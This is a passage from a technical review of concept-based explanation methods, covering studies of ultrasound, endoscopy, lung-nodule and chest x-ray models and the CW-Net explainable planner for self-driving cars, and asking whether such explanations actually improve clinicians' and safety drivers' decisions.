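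The two main studies cannot show whether feedback of this kind works better than a justification. Bashir and colleagues did not measure any scans made with the feedback, and Nicolson and colleagues tested only explanations that nobody could act on. Even if both had measured accuracy, comparing them would not isolate the effect of feedback, because the studies also differ in whether they used named concepts or prototypes and a live scan or a still image.

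The Copenhagen group has registered a trial that would fill much of this gap. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)*, it randomly assigns 75 medical students to one of three kinds of help: only a verdict on the plane, the verdict with outlines and descriptions of the anatomy, or a poster of the standard planes. One student from each group scans the same pregnant woman, whose fetus an expert has measured within the previous five days. Comparing the first two groups would show what the explanation adds for beginners. The trial began in February 2024 and was due to end that September, but AI Analytics' entry of the same name lists its status as unknown, and the Copenhagen researchers do not appear to have published any results.

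Its other registered trials would leave the question open. One, described in a trial directory (Syfrah, 2024), gives half of 92 clinicians explainable feedback on ultrasound images of blood flow and the other half no feedback, so any benefit could come from the verdict alone. A newer one, listed in Tundra Space's *Impact of AI Feedback on Ultrasound Biometry Accuracy Across the Expertise Levels*, has not started recruiting. It will compare scans with and without AI among novices, intermediates and experts, and check the estimated weights against the babies' birth weights. That should show whose measurements improve with real-time feedback, but this trial also has no group that gets the verdict without the reasons.

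## Endoscopy and lung imaging: what specialists say about concept explanations

Most researchers who consult doctors about concept explanations ask for their opinions but do not measure their decisions. This is much easier than running a reader study because it takes only a questionnaire and a handful of specialists. Researchers can use the opinions to improve a display or rule it out. But in a small study of lung nodules that collected both opinions and diagnoses, the radiologists who called the explanations helpful tended to make worse diagnoses with the fullest ones when the model was wrong.

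### One heat map per concept

Storås and colleagues asked five gastroenterologists to judge several ways of explaining their network, which sorts images of the gut into normal and abnormal. One was GradCAM, a common method for making heat maps. Another was a chart of TCAV scores for two concepts, polyps and surgical instruments. The rest came from concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.

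CRP extends an older method that traces an output backwards through the network. Each neuron adds up contributions from the layer below, and each contribution is an activation $a_i$ multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$. The older method treats the output score as a quantity called relevance and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

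Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of it that goes to neuron $i$. At the pixels, the relevance forms an ordinary heat map, in which the effects of everything the network detected overlap. CRP separates them:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the output to explain, such as "abnormal".
2. Pass the relevance back to one layer. The layer consists of channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image. A channel's total relevance measures how much it contributed to the output.
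3. Keep the relevance of one channel, set the others to zero, and continue down to the pixels. This gives a heat map for that channel alone.
4. Search a collection of images for those in which the channel had the most relevance. A person looks at them and names what they have in common.

Suppose an "abnormal" score of 2.0 is the sum of 1.6 from a polyp channel, 0.6 from an instrument channel and −0.2 from a third. An ordinary heat map combines all three. A heat map for the polyp channel divides only the 1.6 among parts of the image, so a patch that supplied three quarters of that channel's input receives 1.2.

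The fourth step uses relevance because a channel can respond strongly to something that does not support the output. In a network for everyday photographs, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to the buttons on a remote control, but one of them, the channel for keyboard keys, counted against the answer "remote control".

The method assumes that one channel represents one concept, and a person has to name that concept. Storås and colleagues started with the concept names and used concept activation vectors to shortlist 9 to 12 channels for each concept and type of image. They then looked at the heat maps and chose one channel.

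They also used prototype maps, a technique from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023). For every image of a class, the technique lists the relevance of each channel, which makes the image a point in a space with one dimension per channel (2,048 in the gut network). It then fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to the points. The centre of each cluster is a typical combination of concepts, which the display illustrates with the closest real image. Subtracting the centre from a new image's relevance values shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. The map reduces the points to two dimensions, so that images the network handled similarly lie close together. A companion table, the prototype-concept matrix, shows how much each concept counted in each cluster.

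### Five gastroenterologists

All five participants were highly experienced endoscopists who knew something about machine learning. They answered nine questions about sample explanations and did not diagnose anything.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heat maps | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| CRP heat maps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
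| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Prototype maps and matrices | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers | Positive |
| Preferred type | GradCAM | Matrices | GradCAM or CRP, depending on use | None | GradCAM, CRP and TCAV together |

Four of the five participants wanted an explanation, but they disagreed on which kind. They repeatedly asked for the simplest possible displays, and most wanted only one type of explanation at a time. This counted against CRP, which adds a heat map for each concept. The third participant would use GradCAM to find something abnormal and CRP to work out what it was. The fifth liked having several explanations because they complemented each other.

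The fourth participant was reluctant to receive any explanations during a procedure and thought scientists would get more out of them. Storås and colleagues note that endoscopists are busy and often have to decide quickly, so if the model is working for the right reasons, an explanation may only distract them. Another participant pointed out that a doctor who sees a heat map highlight something unexpected may lose trust in a correct answer.

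The prototype displays look more popular in the table than in the comments. Three participants were positive about them and a fourth saw a use for them in development, but participants also found them hard to interpret and the example images too small. Storås and colleagues list them as not preferred for clinical use, so a "positive" response evidently did not mean that the participant wanted to use the display in the clinic.

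They conclude that none of the methods meets the requirements for clinical use yet, although all can give developers and researchers useful information. For the clinic, they suggest merging the CRP maps into one image with a colour for each concept and adding concepts for the surface structure of polyps, which might help doctors characterise a polyp faster.

Wanting a simpler display is a good reason to simplify it, but doesn't show which display works best. Achtibat and colleagues had tested CRP on online workers, with 25 in each of five groups. Each group saw one type of explanation and had to decide whether a black border around a photograph had influenced a network's answer.

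| | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 73% |
| GradCAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients, another heat-map method | 54% | 50% |

Workers rated CRP the least clear, even though they did best with it. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than guessing. The workers were lay people looking for a flaw they had been told about, so the result is weak evidence about endoscopists. But it shows that people can rate displays in nearly the reverse order of how useful they are for a task.

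### Six radiologists and a model that was wrong half the time

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) collected opinions and diagnoses from the same six radiologists at the University Hospital of Ulm. Their model, Proto-Caps, rates lung nodules (small growths that show up on CT scans) from 1 to 5 for how likely they are to be malignant.

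Proto-Caps first scores visual attributes that radiologists already use, such as how round a lung nodule is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes (spiculation). For each attribute, it picks the most similar stored example. It then computes the malignancy rating from its internal representations of those examples. The radiologist sees concepts and prototypes together, for instance a spiculation score of 2 and a picture of a nodule with similar spiculation. The malignancy rating uses more information than the displayed scores show, since the internal representations contain more than one number per attribute.

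The radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 they saw only the model's malignancy rating, for another 12 they also saw attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw scores and prototypes. The model is normally about 93% accurate, but the researchers chose the nodules so that it was wrong on half of them. Each radiologist therefore saw 18 errors, compared with about three in the first DKFZ melanoma experiment.

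Afterwards, five of the six said that the attribute scores had helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Three said the scores made their work easier, and four said the prototypes did. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria. One wrote that the examples could make a radiologist look again at parts of a nodule they had not considered at first.

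When the model was right, the radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate with each layer of explanation. When it was wrong, adding attribute scores made little difference, but radiologists who saw both scores and prototypes were less accurate than when they saw only the model's rating. Their confidence in the model was about the same in all three displays when it was right, but tended to rise with the amount of explanation when it was wrong.

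Proto-Caps was meant to have the opposite effect. According to *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), a visible mismatch between a nodule and its prototype should make the user suspicious of the rating. The prototypes may be quite accurate. *FunnyNodules* (2025) reports that, on artificial nodules whose attributes were known exactly, the chosen prototype had the right value at least 86% of the time for every attribute. But a prototype can match a nodule's margin perfectly even when the malignancy rating is wrong, and then the user has no mismatch to notice.

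Gallée and colleagues call this a primary investigation, and it is too small to be more than that. With six radiologists and six wrong ratings per display, each of the lower accuracies is based on 36 judgements, so one changed answer would move it by almost three percentage points. They report no significance tests. Each nodule also seems to have appeared in only one of the three displays. If so, the nodules shown with prototypes may simply have been harder to judge.

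The radiologists also worked from a single flat image, without patient history or the scrolling and contrast settings they are used to. Gallée and colleagues suspect this made them less sure and easier to persuade. Four of the six wanted the model to use more information, such as the nodule's size and the patient's risk factors.

If the pattern is real, an ordinary trial could easily miss it, because a model that is right 93% of the time makes few errors.

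### Concepts chosen by radiologists

The Ulm radiologists liked the attributes because they matched their own criteria. Two chest x-ray models were designed mainly to achieve this match. The first is XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model that Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) describe in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. A consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the findings that indicate each of five conditions or a healthy chest, and these findings became 17 concepts. A program then searched the written reports of 35,893 x-rays for the findings, skipping phrases such as "no nodule", so nobody had to label the images by hand.

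XpertXAI shows the two concepts it is most confident it has detected. These need not be the two that contributed most to the diagnosis.

A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored explanations from XpertXAI and three heat-map methods for 60 x-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The heat-map methods, applied to an ordinary network, mostly scored 0. They often highlighted clear areas of lung or places outside the lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy x-rays and most of the cancerous ones. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

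Rafferty and colleagues also compared the model's concepts with those in the written reports of 3,590 test x-rays. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that were in the report, recall is the share of the report's concepts that the model identified, and F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| XCBs, a bottleneck model that learns its own concepts | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 |
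| CXR-LLaVA, a chatbot that writes reports | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 |

F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would give 0.82, 0.70 and 0.53. The published figures are all higher, probably because the researchers averaged over the concepts in different ways. The models rank in the same order either way.

The design of the comparison favours XpertXAI, however. Its training labels came from the same list of phrases that the researchers used to score all three models. The researchers also counted only XpertXAI's top two concepts but the top five from XCBs, which makes false positives more likely for XCBs. The radiologist who scored the explanations also appears to have chosen the concepts.

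Some of the explanations also come close to repeating the diagnosis. The only concept for a healthy chest is "unremarkable", and the only one for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means. A radiologist can rightly call "unremarkable" fully relevant to a healthy x-ray without learning anything from it.

The second model, XpertCausal, comes from Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. Most bottleneck models go from findings to disease. XpertCausal models how diseases produce findings, then works backwards. A radiologist marked each pairing of 11 concepts and six labels as strong, weak or absent, and the model may use only the links that the radiologist allowed. Each disease a patient has gives a finding another chance to appear, so the model multiplies together the chances that each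 possible cause fails to produce it:

$$\Pr(\text{finding present}) = 1 - (1-b)(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the strengths of the links from the patient's $n$ diseases to the finding, and $b$ is the chance that the finding appears without any of them. Suppose opacities, hazy white areas on the x-ray, appear in 5% of people without disease, and that the link from pneumonia has a strength of 0.4. A patient with pneumonia then has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 43% chance of showing them. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and no other disease is involved, Bayes' rule turns an observed opacity into a probability of pneumonia of 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.045), or about 49%.

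Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with a version free to learn any link. AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, was 0.797 for XpertCausal, 0.763 for the free version and 0.736 for XpertXAI. Links the radiologist had marked as strong had an average weight of 0.73 in XpertCausal and 0.58 in the free version. The free version learned some strange links, including one with a weight of 0.46 from a collapsed lung to "unremarkable". XpertCausal's top few reasons covered more of the findings in the written reports, although the free version was slightly ahead when each model gave five reasons.

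This is decent evidence that a radiologist's knowledge can improve a model's predictions. It doesn't show whether the explanations help radiologists, and Rafferty and colleagues call a formal evaluation by radiologists an important next step.

### Why agreement is not enough

Other recent projects also rely on expert ratings. For *RadPRISM* (2026), readers judged whether each concept predicted by a chest x-ray model was correct. On one dataset, they accepted 98% of its predictions about pacemakers but only 77% of those about feeding tubes. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist, who did not know the true diagnoses, assessed 20 breast-imaging cases and scored separately whether the model had interpreted each concept correctly, combined the concepts logically and justified its final category.

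Le and colleagues treat expert judgements of this kind and better decisions by clinicians as two separate levels of evidence, and warn that passing one level does not imply passing another. Suppose a radiologist reading 100 x-rays alone would get 90 right. Explanations can add correct diagnoses only among the other ten, but they can be rated well on the 90 for naming what the radiologist has already seen, which does not change the diagnosis. On the remaining ten, a useful explanation would have to point to something the radiologist had overlooked or misjudged, and a radiologist who still disagrees may well mark it as irrelevant. A system that corrects no mistakes could therefore be rated above one that corrects five.

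Specialists also tend to rate an explanation separately from the answer it supports. "Mass" and "irregular hilum" are generally good reasons to suspect cancer, even when the model has misread a blood vessel. The Ulm study suggests that plausible reasons are most dangerous when the model makes this kind of mistake.

Low ratings are also informative, but they don't show what has gone wrong. A heat map that highlights a spot outside the lungs is useless to a radiologist looking for cancer. It may still accurately show that the network relies on something outside the lungs, which its developers would want to know.

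### Finding faults in the model

Developers used concept scores this way from the start. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades the severity of diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, most of the scores for grade 4 agreed with what doctors look for. The mismatch mentioned earlier was a high score for aneurysms at the mild grade. The doctor they consulted responded that she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance at that grade. TCAV could not make this change, but its score helped her describe a specific fault.

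Concept scores can depart from the clinical criteria because of the data as well as the network. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the analysis on another network and found that abnormal small vessels within the retina had the highest score for grade 2, although doctors associate them mainly with grade 3. They used the score to decide where to look, but had to examine the data to find out why it was high. Several images labelled grade 2 did contain such vessels, and the network had also graded several grade 3 eyes as 2.

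They also built a bottleneck model for the same task, but only one dataset, with 1,842 images, had labels for all six concepts. On a test set drawn from four sources, this model graded 24.8% of the images correctly, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network, which was trained on far more images. This gives developers who want to check a working network a practical reason to prefer a method that doesn't change it. Storås and Sundgaard had not yet asked any ophthalmologists about either kind of explanation.

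CRP heat maps showed that the gut network relied on instruments as evidence for "normal", a reliance TCAV had not detected. This fits the pasting test by Storås and colleagues, in which accuracy fell on abnormal images but rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones. CRP also linked instruments marked with the number 20 to "abnormal", along with a concept for black edges and text, even though the researchers had already cropped the images to remove black edges.

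The gastroenterologists were more useful for interpreting the prototypes than for judging clinical displays. They recognised most of the unnamed prototypes as particular diseases or parts of the gut, and noticed that polyps dyed blue formed a separate cluster. One explained that this matters because programs tend to count a polyp as several when its appearance changes during a procedure.

Developers can treat each of these findings as a guess and test it by altering the images or collecting new ones, so a misleading explanation wastes some of their time. An endoscopist who sees a misleading explanation during a procedure has to decide without being able to test it this way.

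## A self-driving car that shows its safety driver what it has recognised

People testing a self-driving car can investigate a puzzling explanation in ways an endoscopist cannot in the middle of a procedure. They can drive past the same spot again, or remove the object they suspect and see whether the car still brakes. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) used concept explanations this way in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), came from MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis. It ran on a real car with a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the wheel ready to take over. As the car drove, a display showed how strongly the system detected concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

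The display led the driver to give up wrong beliefs about why the car was braking. The evidence is a handful of incidents on a test track and an online experiment about what people believed afterwards. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2026, with new experiments on whether people could predict what the car would do.

### How the planner chooses a path

CW-Net explains the motion planner, the part of the software that decides where the car will go in the next few seconds. Other software has already detected the surrounding vehicles and people. The planner belongs to a family that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced at Motional. Their version works in four steps:

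1. A generator proposes candidate trajectories, each a list of future positions and speeds. There are usually 50 to 150, ranging from a hard brake to moderate acceleration.
2. A safety filter checks what would happen if the car followed a candidate for one second and then braked firmly while the vehicles ahead braked hard. It discards the candidate if the gap would fall below 1.5 metres.
3. A neural network gives each remaining candidate a reward, a number that says how good it is.
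4. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

Engineers wrote the rules for the generator and the filter by hand, and only the rewards come from learning. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network on about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. Nobody told it what a good trajectory was worth. It had to find rewards that made the human driver's choices likely, under the assumption that a candidate $\tau_i$ with reward $r_i$ is chosen with probability

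$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose there are only two candidates, continuing with a reward of 1.4 and braking with a reward of 0.5. The formula gives continuing a probability of 0.71. If the human driver braked in that scene, training raises the reward for braking relative to the reward for continuing.

In outline, the planner that Kenny and colleagues started from has an encoder $e$, which summarises the scene $x$ as a list of numbers $z$, and a final layer $h$, which computes the rewards:

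$$z = e(x), \qquad r_i = h(z, \tau_i), \qquad \tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i} r_i$$

The chosen trajectory, $\tau^*$, is the candidate with the highest reward. The numbers in $z$ aren't labelled with named concepts, so an engineer who looks at them after an unexpected stop can't tell from them why the car stopped.

### Concepts in place of the final layer

CW-Net leaves the encoder frozen, exactly as the original training left it, and replaces the final layer with two new parts. A concept classifier $g$ turns the encoder's output into concept scores $c$, and a new reward layer $h'$ computes the rewards from those:

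$$c = g(z), \qquad r'_i = h'(c, \tau_i)$$

This turns the finished planner into a kind of concept bottleneck model. CW-Net changes the end of the network so that its output has to depend on the concepts, whereas TCAV only tests whether a concept matters to a finished network. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and designed it to mimic the original planner's driving decisions.

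In the two-candidate example, suppose the new layer gives braking a reward of 0.5 and continuing a reward of $2 - 3c$, where $c$ is the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". If the score is 0.2, continuing is worth 1.4 and the car continues. If the score is 0.8, continuing is worth −0.4 and the car brakes. Only the score matters at this stage, so the car would also brake on an empty road if the score were wrongly 0.8.

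### Nearly the same driving from inaccurate concepts

In simulation, changing the final layer altered the driving metrics by less than 1%. The concept classifier, however, was right only 54% of the time on average. Its recall was 77%, but its precision was 23%, so more than three in four of its detections were wrong.

These three figures fit together if a typical concept is present in about 16% of scenes. They are averages over concepts that may differ a great deal, so the following reconstruction for 1,000 scenes is rough:

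| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects it | 126 | 423 |
| Classifier does not detect it | 38 | 413 |

The classifier wrongly detects an absent concept about half the time, so a detection raises the chance that the concept is present only from 16% to 23%. A non-detection is a little more informative because it lowers the chance to about 8%.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. In the data that Phan-Minh and colleagues used, the car was approaching a stopped vehicle in 8.4% of scenes, so random guesses at that concept would have a precision of 8.4%. Even so, the low precision is hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately, unless the classifier improved a lot between 2024 and 2026.

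Surprisingly, the car drives almost as well as before even though its decisions pass through concepts that are wrong nearly half the time. The new reward layer learned from the classifier's actual scores, mistakes included, so it may have learned to discount the unreliable ones. The scores are also graded, and the difference between 0.41 and 0.43 may give the reward layer useful information, in which case part of the driving depends on leakage. Either way, the 1% figure shows that the wrapper did little harm to the driving, but not that good driving needs the named concepts.

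### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues describe three situations from a closed course. In the first, the car stopped near parked cars. For this situation, the team used a different variant of CW-Net, in which the original final layer drove the car and the concept classifier ran in parallel. The displayed scores came from the same encoder as the decision but did not influence it, much as in the second DKFZ melanoma model, where the signs and the diagnosis were separate outputs. The driver could learn from a high score what the encoder's output contained, and perhaps use it to guess when the car would stop next, but could not tell from it whether the concept had caused the stop.

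*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a better example from Motional, where Tomov is an engineer. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. So the team removed the cone, and the car still stopped. They could then predict the stop with or without a cone, and Tomov writes that they eventually resolved the fault.

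Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's belief and refuted it, but it was a weaker test of whether the stopped-vehicle score caused the braking. Something else at that spot, such as a feature of the map, could have made the car brake while the score happened to be high. The architecture allows a sharper test, called a concept intervention. Researchers could set the score to zero, recompute the rewards, and see whether the planner now prefers to keep going, as it would in the two-candidate example. Tomov's further claim, that the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of its past training data, would need evidence from that data.

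In the third situation, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist. The driver believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the score for the cyclist concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives the clearest account of what later analysis found. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured this experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner kept choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system kept overriding them.

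This is the most valuable of the three, because nothing in the car's behaviour looked wrong. A driver would question an unexplained stop beside a cone, but a car that stops for a cyclist every time gives its driver more confidence with each run, and here that confidence was misplaced. The driver's extra caution is also the only change in behaviour that is directly relevant to safety. According to MIT News, a driver who knows this could slow down or take over sooner in similar situations, which is plausible, but nobody measured it.

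If the planner received no information about cyclists, the classifier could detect them only from indirect hints, such as the layout of the road. Its score would then have been about equally uninformative whether or not a cyclist was in front of the car. The driver could not have identified this fault from one low score, because the classifier also misses about a quarter of the concepts it does have information about. Caution was sensible under either explanation. An engineer could have found the fault without any display, by checking the planner's list of inputs or testing the classifier on scenes with cyclists.

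The situations were also selected. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth afterwards, and in the remaining ones the display was instructive. They show that such cases exist, but judging how often a driver would meet one would require a log of every reading over many hours of driving, including false readings that had no consequences.

### What a wrong reading can tell a driver

Precision compares the classifier's output with the road, but the driver can already see through the windscreen whether there is a cyclist or a stopped vehicle. The driver can't see what the planner is working with. In the second and third situations, the reading was useful because it was false as a description of the road. A dermatologist is in a harder position because they are still trying to find out the lesion's true diagnosis, so they can't compare the model's signs with it.

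Low precision is still a problem because a false reading can coincide with a stop by chance. If the classifier reports an absent concept about half the time, "approaching stopped vehicle" would appear on the display beside the cone about half the time, whatever made the car brake. One match between an odd stop and a false reading is therefore weak evidence that the two are connected. The evidence is stronger if the reading appears at every stop and disappears when the car drives through, so the runs without a stop matter as much as the stops.

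Mismatches between the display and the road would also be too common to serve as a warning. If the screen showed five concepts, each right 54% of the time and independent of the others, at least one would be wrong in 95% of scenes. The driver would have to stay cautious almost all the time or get used to mismatches, and a driver who had got used to them would have missed the cyclist.

The readings helped on the track because the driver had a specific question when the car stopped for no visible reason or was about to pass a cyclist, and only one of several concepts was relevant. Following up a wrong reading wasted little time, since moving a cone takes a minute. As with the gut network, even a fairly unreliable readout can be useful if people can check it.

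### When another system brakes

Tomov describes CW-Net's explanations as "causally faithful", meaning that the concepts determine the car's behaviour rather than being made up afterwards to explain it. This is true by construction for the step from concepts to rewards, as it is for any bottleneck model. He also says, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but later in the same article he explains that the car braked for the cyclist because of a backup system.

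The two statements conflict because the planner does not have final control of the car. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes the software used to run the planner on the car. The software treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch, adds limits based on the edges of the road and the predicted movements of other road users, and computes a new trajectory within those limits. In the software's strictest setting, the car always stays behind anything that is about to cross its path. Kenny and colleagues do not say whether Lab2Car or some other backup stopped the car for the cyclist, but this kind of rule would make the car stop.

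Heim and colleagues tested how much these rules can hide a planner's mistakes, using a different learned planner on a private track. With the limits for moving objects switched off, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. The researchers replayed those scenes in simulation and confirmed that the planned path would have ended in a collision. The driver never had to take over with the limits on, so someone watching only those runs would have thought the planner could follow traffic safely.

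A concept reading from CW-Net is thus faithful to the planner's choice of trajectory, which may differ from what the car does. Rules also act before that choice. In the design by Phan-Minh and colleagues, the safety filter removes candidate trajectories before the network scores them, and if only hard braking is left, the car brakes hard whatever the concepts are. A driver who took the display as an account of the car's movements would have been puzzled by the stop in the cyclist case, because no concept explained it. The missing explanation was a clue that a second system had braked, but only for someone who knew that such a system existed.

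The planner's output is its planned path, which corresponds to the bare diagnosis in the medical studies. Near the cyclist, this path continued into a collision while the car was stopping. A simpler display, such as a screen showing the path or a light that came on whenever a backup overrode the planner, would have warned the driver more directly than a low score for one concept. Heim and colleagues recommend that engineers compare the planned and final paths to uncover unsafe planning. The planned path might have helped less beside the cone. If the stop there was the planner's own decision, the path would have shown it, but only the concept suggested a reason. Concepts therefore probably add most when the planner's own decision is strange and least when another system has corrected it.

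### Doubting one wrong belief

On the track, the driver was working with the researchers, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 120 people. They randomly assigned participants to see CW-Net's explanation or not, then asked how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it.

The effect size, $d$, was 1.58. This is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group, which was therefore about 1.3 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who had seen no explanation would agree with the wrong belief more strongly than a random person who had seen one about 87% of the time. With 60 people in each group, the uncertainty around the 2.09-point difference would be about half a point either way, so chance can't account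 for the difference. The effect is much larger than any in the melanoma or ultrasound studies.

But the task was also much easier than diagnosing a lesion. For example, a display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" offers an alternative to the belief that the car stopped for the cone. People who simply accept what the display shows will then doubt that the cone was the reason, even if they understand nothing about the planner. The experiment shows that people understood the explanation's message and found it more convincing than the driver's guess.

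The message was right in this case because the researchers had chosen a belief they knew to be wrong, so someone who believed every reading would have done perfectly. That approach would fail whenever the driver's first belief was correct and the display was misleading, which could happen often when most detections are false. Testing both kinds of case could show whether people were judging the explanation or just following it.

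A person can also doubt one belief without having a good mental model, despite the article's title. They might learn that the cone was not the cause and still have no idea whether the car will stop at the next junction.

### The version in *Nature*

The journal version, published on 2 September 2026, partly fills this gap. It includes online studies in which people predicted the car's behaviour. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and that the other, on awareness of the traffic situation, had 99 participants after those who failed attention checks were excluded. In the larger study, the comparison group saw the car's speed and steering instead of concepts. People who saw concepts predicted better, including when something surprising happened. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither it nor The Rundown gives its size.

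Prediction is a better outcome to measure than agreement with a belief, and comparing concepts with speed and steering is fairer than comparing them with no information. But speed and steering are still an easy baseline to beat, because they describe only what the car is doing now. A planned path would show what the car is set to do next. If people who saw the path predicted just as well without concepts, the concepts would have added nothing to the system's output.

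The team made the recordings for the larger study on public roads, with a person driving the car. If participants had to predict the car's movements in these recordings, the concepts cannot have caused those movements. The concepts could still have helped by pointing out a relevant feature of the traffic, such as a stopped vehicle ahead that a viewer had overlooked. But any good hazard warning could give a driver the same help, and that help would not depend on the explanation being faithful to the planner.

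None of the studies measured whether people with explanations intervene at better moments or have fewer accidents. Researchers could test the timing of interventions without waiting for crashes. Safety drivers on a closed course could face some situations that the planner handles well and some that it handles badly, with either the planned path alone or the path and the concepts on the screen. Researchers would need to count needless takeovers as well as late ones, because a display that made drivers nervous about everything would also reduce late takeovers.

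The project's website, as summarised by The Rundown, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. According to the website, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a finished product would have to avoid distracting them. At 15 metres per second, the speed limit on the Las Vegas Strip, a car travels 30 metres while its driver reads the display for two seconds. The safety driver who had learned over repeated runs that the planner ignores cyclists could act on that knowledge without looking at the screen.

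## Telling drivers and passengers why the car acts

Unusually, Kenny and colleagues showed a driving model's own concepts to someone in the car. Most researchers who build concepts into driving models test only the models' accuracy, and many who study drivers and passengers write or edit the explanations themselves. Experiments on drivers and passengers show fairly clearly that wrong explanations make passengers uneasy, even when the car drives just as well. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help a driver step in at the right moment.

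### Scene descriptions as concepts

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, built a model that predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead from video of real driving. They wanted it to help explain, for example, whether a driver had dropped back because of the traffic or because they now preferred a larger gap. Nobody had to label the video frames with concepts:

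1. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, a language model, to list traffic scenes. They added descriptions that people had written for nuScenes, a collection of city driving. This gave 643 concepts, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway".
2. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns each video frame $x$ and each description $s$ into a list of numbers, $g_{\text{image}}(x)$ and $g_{\text{text}}(s)$.
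3. The concept score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(x,s) = \frac{g_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot g_{\text{text}}(s)}{\|g_{\text{image}}(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{text}}(s)\|}$$

4. A second network reads the scores for a whole sequence of frames, together with the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance, and predicts the steering angle or distance.

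If each list had only two numbers, a frame at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a description at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0).

In the fourth step, the car's recent steering and distance bypass the concept bottleneck and go directly to the second network. This is a major weakness because the distance a moment ago predicts the current distance very well. Echterhoff and colleagues do not report results for a version with this history but no concepts, which would have shown how much the concepts contributed.

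They describe the model's accuracy as competitive with that of black-box models, which have no named concepts. The table gives average errors, with distances in metres:

| | Highway, steering | Highway, distance | City, steering | City, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapFormer, a black-box model | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Black-box image features, same second network | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
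| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 concepts picked at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

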